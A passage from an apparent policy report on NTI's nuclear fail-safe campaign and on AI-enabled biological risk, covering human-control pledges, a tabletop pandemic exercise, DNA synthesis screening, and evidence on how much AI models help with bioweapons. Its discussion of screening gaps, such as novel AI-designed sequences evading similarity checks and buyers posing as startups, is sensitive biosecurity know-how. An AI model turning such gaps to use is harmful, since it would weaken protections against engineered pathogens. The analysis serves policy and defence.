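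### Taking fail-safe to other countries

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2023, the EASLG called on all nuclear-armed states to conduct internal reviews. Moniz and Nunn signed as leaders of the group, along with former British defence secretary Des Browne, German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger and former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov. Thirty-four others from 12 countries also signed. In 2025 the group issued another statement, *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War*, which APLN lists among the resources for its fail-safe work.

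The February 2026 statement has 75 signatories, by APLN's count, including a former commander of India's strategic forces, a former Pakistani general and army chief, and two Chinese experts. They called for stronger safeguards and said that the process "could include" reviews, a softer request than the 2023 signatories' call for reviews. They also asked the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to consider a joint statement in support.

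Russia is the largest gap in the campaign's participation. Ivanov was no longer a convener in 2026, and no former Russian official signed. APLN and the European Leadership Network have held workshops since 2024 with partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom, but none in Russia. Moniz and Nunn noted in 2019 that Russia and the United States held more than 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons, but the campaign has so far made most of its new contacts in other nuclear-armed countries.

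China has received the most attention. Moniz and Nunn led a delegation to Beijing in October 2025, a month before Moniz stepped down as chief executive. The delegation included James Ellis, a retired admiral who once commanded American nuclear forces. It met Chinese foreign ministry representatives before or after a two-day workshop. The agreed account, NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), records that a fail-safe review needs no negotiation, treaty or verification, and that a state need not share its results. Participants listed AI, cyber and space systems as possible sources of weakness to discuss later.

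They agreed to keep promoting a Chinese review, though they did not announce one. They also agreed to move the talks from "Track 2", where private experts meet, to "Track 1.5", where serving officials join them. The Chinese side invited American experts to a 2026 arms control forum that the defence ministry hosts in Changsha. This is real progress in access, but the people who could order a Chinese review have not publicly promised to do so.

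NTI's next event on the subject was a private roundtable with 25 experts and officials on 2 April 2026. Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear and emerging technology policy, spoke about the obstacles to US-China talks on nuclear weapons and AI. Participants thought that progress would need direction from the two countries' presidents. NTI's account does not mention Moniz.

### What governments have promised about human control

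Governments have been more willing to promise human control than to order fail-safe reviews. The United States, the United Kingdom and France agreed in 2022 on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches, according to *When the world's at stake* in War on the Rocks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that joined neither statement.

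Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) judges that the Biden–Xi statement helped because it eased fears that a major power might automate its launch decisions. Published before President Trump's May 2026 summit with Xi, the article reports that his administration was willing to discuss AI there. It proposes that one side share its assessment of a particular military AI system and let the other side correct it. It is unclear whether the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi added anything to the 2024 commitment.

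Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

All these texts leave open what the human must control. The Biden–Xi statement covers the final decision but not the briefing behind it. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review went further, promising a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out. That would cover the analysts at NORAD and the staff who write the briefing. Two governments could therefore claim to keep humans in control while one lets software assess an attack without human involvement.

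Gryazin also complains that the 2024 statement did not define how the commitment should work in practice. He proposes that, at a minimum, leaders should know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the authority and time to disregard them. This standard is much closer to Moniz's concerns than a rule about who gives the final order. Gryazin signed the February 2026 fail-safe statement, so his support for reviews is not independent of the campaign.

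The commitments have no enforcement either. Nobody inspects the systems, and a government that breaks its word faces no automatic penalty. The commitments can still be useful, because they let an officer or diplomat who objects to an automated launch system cite the president's promise instead of just a personal opinion. But that works only against plain violations, and an overconfident briefing system would not look like a violation.

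### The Rome Declaration

The broadest recent appeal came from a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and AI industry representatives near Rome in July 2026. The meeting produced the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), commonly known as the Rome Declaration. Pugwash, a disarmament organisation that helped run the meeting, describes it in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

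Participants called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and said that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. They also called on nuclear states to hold fail-safe reviews. That call is a success for an idea Nunn and Moniz have promoted since 2020, although it is unclear whether Moniz took part, and the declaration lists no signatories. Much of the declaration goes beyond the fail-safe campaign, including its appeal for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development.

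The reviews requested in the declaration are also narrow in scope, since they would protect nuclear forces from "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". That wording does not cover errors by a warning system that the armed forces installed deliberately. Elsewhere the participants ask states to extend decision time and abandon launch on warning, the practice of firing before enemy missiles land. Those two measures would do more to address such errors.

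### Could anyone verify a limit on AI?

A treaty on AI in nuclear systems would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles because silos are large and fixed in place. But a computer at a warning centre looks the same whether or not it runs an AI model, and staff could install one the day after the inspectors left. To be confident, inspectors would need access to the code and the networks. Nuclear powers are unlikely to give a rival that access, because the rival could use what it learned to attack those systems.

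AI's useful applications make a treaty harder to verify. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* identifies opportunities for AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. A sensible treaty would allow these uses, so finding AI at a nuclear site would not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to establish how officers use it during a crisis, when no inspector would be present.

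Gryazin thinks the treaty deserves serious consideration but would start with measures that don't depend on inspection. States could exchange their national principles for human control, give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agree how to use hotlines after an AI-related incident. His model is the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange military information and announce large exercises. A government could still lie about its principles, but notice of an exercise is easier to check because other countries can often see the exercise.

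Countries have their own reasons to carry out fail-safe reviews, whereas a ban on a useful weapon tempts each side to cheat. A mistaken launch would be a catastrophe for the country that made it, whatever its rivals had done about their own systems. That is a good argument for coded locks and for testing warning software, which do little to reduce a country's military strength.

The argument is weaker for measures that slow a launch. A government that fears a first strike may worry about losing its missiles during ten extra minutes of deliberation. It might accept the delay only if its rival did too, and it would want a way to verify that. Moniz's concern is largely about time, so reviews that don't address launch speed would leave part of it unresolved.

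Secrecy also lets a state announce a review, change nothing and take the credit. Not requiring countries to share results probably makes Beijing more likely to consider a review, but it also means that one country's review does little to reassure another. The United States could help by publishing an unclassified account of what its 2022–24 reviewers recommended on AI, which would give other governments a more recent example to follow than submarine locks. It has already released parts of the 1992 report.

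## AI-enabled biological risk and the safeguards NTI promotes

Moniz has pointed out that a government can inspect its own nuclear forces, while companies and universities own most of the AI tools that could help someone misuse biology. He appears to have said far less about biology than about nuclear weapons, and most of what he has said is brief or co-written.

When NTI started a biosecurity initiative some years before the current AI boom, Moniz spoke about the benefits and risks of biotechnology. The remark NTI quotes does not mention AI. In February 2024 he said of biological threats that "the stakes couldn't be higher" (NTI, 2024). NTI says in the press release that AI makes these threats worse, but the quotation from Moniz refers only to "rapid technology advances".

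His fullest statement is a foreword he signed with the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger, who had also joined the fail-safe appeal. It opens a staff report by Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*. Moniz and Ischinger compare AI in biology with the discovery of the atomic nucleus, which led to both power stations and bombs. They write that governments controlled the nuclear programmes, whereas the new tools give individuals and private organisations abilities they never had before. They cite a finding by the AI company Anthropic that a person with a basic technical background could use its latest model to help develop a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. They praise Anthropic for acting on this but doubt that every company will be as responsible. They also think the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, is too slow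 and poorly equipped to cope.

Biology is harder to control than nuclear material because a DNA sequence is a text file that anyone can copy, whereas enriched uranium is difficult to make and inspectors can count and guard it. The closest thing biology has to a controlled material is the custom-made DNA that laboratories order from specialist companies, which is why NTI puts so much effort into screening those orders.

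### Chatbots give advice, biological models make designs

NTI uses the term "AIxBio" for the intersection of AI and the life sciences. It covers both general chatbots and biological AI models, which raise different concerns.

A chatbot learns mainly from human language and can collect published knowledge, explain it to a beginner and suggest why an experiment failed. The worry is that this could let more people attempt work that used to require an expert. A biological AI model learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences, and scientists use it to predict a protein's shape or design a new one. The worry with these models is that a skilled person could use one to create something more harmful than anything in nature.

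In *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), Carter, Wheeler and colleagues expected chatbots to help most with well-described methods and warned that a novice might not notice a chatbot's mistakes. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, reports that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform expert virologists on written questions in the experts' own areas. Developers are also connecting chatbots to biological models, so that a user can describe a goal in plain English and the chatbot will operate the specialised software.

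A pathogen designed on a computer has to be built before it can infect anyone. Somebody must obtain the DNA, get it to work in living cells and test the result, and most designs fail. Teran describes how scientists used Evo, a model trained on genomes, to design 302 versions of a virus that infects bacteria. The scientists needed laboratory tests to find out which were viable, and only 16 were, about 5 per cent.

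Terrorists have failed at this practical work before. Severance and colleagues mention al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both tried to develop biological weapons. Such groups failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because the authorities stopped them in time.

Laboratory robots may reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (spring 2026 edition) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. But these laboratories still handle only particular workflows and can't switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

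### The 2023 report and the forum it led to

Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 30 specialists in AI, biology and policy, then discussed their preliminary findings with them and others at an online workshop in August 2023. They did not seek consensus, and the recommendations are theirs alone. They credit discussions with Moniz and Joan Rohlfing, then NTI's president, with "valuable insights in shaping the report recommendations". This connects Moniz more closely to these proposals than to most staff papers, though it doesn't show which proposals he suggested.

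There are six recommendations:

- set up an international forum to develop safeguards for AI models
- find faster ways for governments to make and change rules
- put existing safeguards into wide use, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and limiting who can use them
- research less certain options, such as controls on biological data and on the computing power needed for training
- strengthen checks at the point where digital designs become physical, including by making DNA screening a legal requirement
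- use AI to prepare for pandemics

NTI acted on the first of these itself. According to NTI, it held an online meeting in April 2024 with more than 25 people, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That group became the AIxBio Global Forum. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists members from Google DeepMind, the research organisation RAND, the DNA maker Twist Bioscience and universities in China, Nigeria and Jordan.

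In July 2025 more than 35 experts signed the AIxBio Global Forum's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025). They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. Moniz is not listed among them. The signatories warned that AI could help more people cause harm, make the worst possible attack more severe, and weaken defences such as vaccines and outbreak detection. They thought someone might be able to use AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature "within the next few years", but called the timing uncertain.

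The signatories asked for safeguards without specifying any law. In *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, NTI itself also asked for more money for research on safeguards, for funders to reward responsible developers, and for governments to spread good practice through guidelines, regulation and financial incentives.

Many of the same people appear throughout this work. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience commented on the 2023 report, belongs to the forum, signed its statement and took part in the Munich exercise. Nikki Teran signed the statement, co-wrote the Munich report and writes the horizon scans, NTI's twice-yearly surveys of the field. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

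### The Munich exercise

Moniz and Ischinger co-chaired a tabletop exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, business and research worked through a fictional pandemic. In the scenario, an extremist group called KILL-9 uses biological AI models to engineer a virus. The group includes trained virologists and poses as a biotechnology startup to buy DNA and equipment. After a little over a year, the pandemic has caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths.

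The participants found the scenario plausible, and none wanted to wait and see. But they began with a story in which the attack had already succeeded, so their reaction is weak evidence of how likely one is. The number of deaths has little to do with AI. The organisers assumed that one in ten infected people would be unable to breathe unaided, that all of those people would die without a ventilator, and that no vaccine would arrive for 400 days. Their model included about 660,000 ventilators worldwide. AI matters only to whether KILL-9 could have made the virus, and some participants said that AI would not remove the difficulty of getting materials and practical skill.

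The discussion of safeguards for biological AI models is more informative, because the participants compared six of them and disagreed.

| Safeguard | How it would work | What the participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Users show who they are and why they need a tool, with stricter checks for riskier tools | The most promising option, and feasible |
| Incentives | Funders make biosecurity a condition of grants | Good support, especially within one country |
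| Built-in screening | The software checks its own designs and blocks or flags dangerous ones | Valuable but immature; one participant said current tools "aren't very good" |
| Codes of conduct | Researchers agree on shared standards | Easy to introduce, but possibly just "security theater" |
| Penalties | Governments use prosecution, sanctions or export controls | Sharply divided |
| Limits on training data | Data owners keep sensitive biological data from developers | The least support, since much of the data is already public |

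A serious weakness of managed access is that other developers can copy a restricted tool. Teran reports that Boltz-1, an open-source rival to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, appeared six months after AlphaFold 3 with comparable abilities and took a quarter of the computing power to train. A developer who restricts a dangerous tool may therefore gain only months, unless rivals restrict theirs too.

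Severance and colleagues made four recommendations after the exercise. They want governments and donors to fund research on safeguards, and governments to set up AI safety institutes that employ biosecurity experts. They also want countries to share good practice through a global platform, suggesting NTI's own forum, and to use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines.

### From a DNA order to a delivery

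DNA synthesis screening means that companies making custom DNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Practice varies, but a careful company works roughly like this:

1. The customer sends a DNA sequence as a computer file, along with a name, an institution and a delivery address.
2. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and flags any close match.
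3. The company checks the customer. It wants to know whether the institution exists, whether the person works there and whether the order fits their research.
4. A trained employee reviews anything suspicious, asks the customer for an explanation if necessary, and decides whether to make the DNA.

People have to make the final judgement because a match is often innocent. A university laboratory developing an influenza vaccine needs influenza genes, and harmless organisms share some genes with dangerous ones. In the Munich scenario, the group got its DNA by pretending to be a legitimate business. A stricter customer check might have exposed that lie, but a better sequence database would not have.

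Most sequence checks look for similarity to known threats, so they could miss an AI-designed protein that does the same job as a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence. AI-designed sequences have already exposed gaps in screening software, and developers have updated their tools in response. Carter and colleagues want screening software to predict what a sequence would do as well as check what it resembles.

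The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) tries to make screening cheaper. At its launch in February 2024, it released the Common Mechanism, software that DNA companies worldwide can use to check orders and customers. NTI saw that no organisation was dedicated solely to preventing the misuse of modern biotechnology, so it developed the idea for IBBIS with international partners and found donors to pay the first operating costs. IBBIS is now independent of NTI. Its first director is Piers Millett, and its headquarters are planned for Geneva.

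Even with cheap software, companies still have reasons to skip the checks. A company that runs them has to pay reviewers and may keep customers waiting, while a competitor that skips them can deliver sooner and charge less. A customer refused by one company can also try another. The effectiveness of voluntary screening therefore depends on the least careful seller, which is the main argument for making screening compulsory.

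### Rules in the United States and abroad

As of spring 2026, no federal law required American DNA companies to screen their orders. The White House published a voluntary framework in April 2024, and the National Institutes of Health attached requirements on buying synthetic DNA to its research funding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). This gave companies that sell to publicly funded scientists a reason to screen, but put little pressure on sales to private buyers. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework. It is unclear whether a new version is in force.

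The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would make screening compulsory, requiring companies to check both the sequence and the customer's identity. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. Teran reports analysts' criticism that the bill relies on similarity to known sequences and so may miss new AI designs. That is a reason to improve the bill's technical standard, but even similarity checks would stop some dangerous orders. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced since the spring.

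Christine Wormuth, Moniz's successor at NTI, has joined other leaders in asking American policymakers to act urgently and set "clear national standards for DNA synthesis screening", according to NTI.

American rules alone would leave a customer free to order from abroad. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*, which NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued in February 2026, calls on all countries to pursue mandatory checks on sequences and customers. Jaime Yassif, then NTI's vice president for biological policy, signed for NTI. The statement came out of a meeting of American and Chinese experts in Beijing in November 2025, a month after the nuclear fail-safe talks there. Neither organization can bind a government, but the statement shows that experts from the two countries can agree on screening.

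### How much does AI help?

Expert opinion has shifted quickly. In August 2024, specialists from OpenAI, RAND and other institutions said that language models at the time did not increase the risk of someone making a bioweapon, according to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024).

Less than two years later, the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, viewed their own models differently. Teran reports that they placed GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, at equivalent levels of risk. The companies judged that the models could meaningfully help people with some technical background, but could not replace an expert in developing a new kind of catastrophic weapon. Anthropic described the catastrophic biological risk that remained after its safeguards as "very low but not negligible". The biosecurity group SecureBio was unsure how well GPT-5.5's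 safeguards would stop people trying to get round them.

In the best-known experiment with beginners, however, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes this randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. The trial is stronger evidence about beginners than any written test because participants had to do the work by hand.

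"No significant difference" does not mean no difference, though, and a trial of this size can miss a fairly large one. Suppose it has two equal groups, and a quarter of the people without AI finish the tasks. AI would have to raise that share to about 47 per cent for the trial to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. (The quarter is only an illustration.)

The trial also tested novices, whereas the developers are most concerned about people who already have some training. Its models were about a year older than those of mid-2026. Research commonly lags behind the latest models. At a meeting of more than 50 experts held by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025, one participant said that the research then shaping policy had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

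The developers are companies assessing their own products, and they may reasonably add safeguards simply because they cannot rule out a danger. Their decisions are good evidence that caution is sensible, but they do not show how many more people could now make a weapon.

A working group that NTI set up with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, brings together people who test models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to make such results easier to compare. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes between testing what a model can do, testing whether its safeguards work, and measuring whether people perform better with its help. A model can beat virologists on a written test and still fail to make a beginner competent in the laboratory. Scores also depend on the settings. The same model may do worse with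 its reasoning effort set to "high" instead of "max", and testers don't always publish which setting they used.

The group does not audit models or publish its membership, and its members may discuss only public information. It can make published results easier to interpret, but it cannot tell a government whether a particular model is safe to release.

The evidence is strong enough to conclude that a mid-2025 chatbot could not readily turn a beginner into a bioweapon maker. There is much weaker evidence on how much the newest models can help a trained biologist, who would also be better able to use a biological AI model's designs. The case for DNA screening does not depend on how much AI helps, because screening can also stop someone who never used it. Limits on the models themselves are harder to set. Several experts Teran consulted complained that the field has produced many tests without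 first deciding how much risk is acceptable, so nobody has agreed which result should stop a release.
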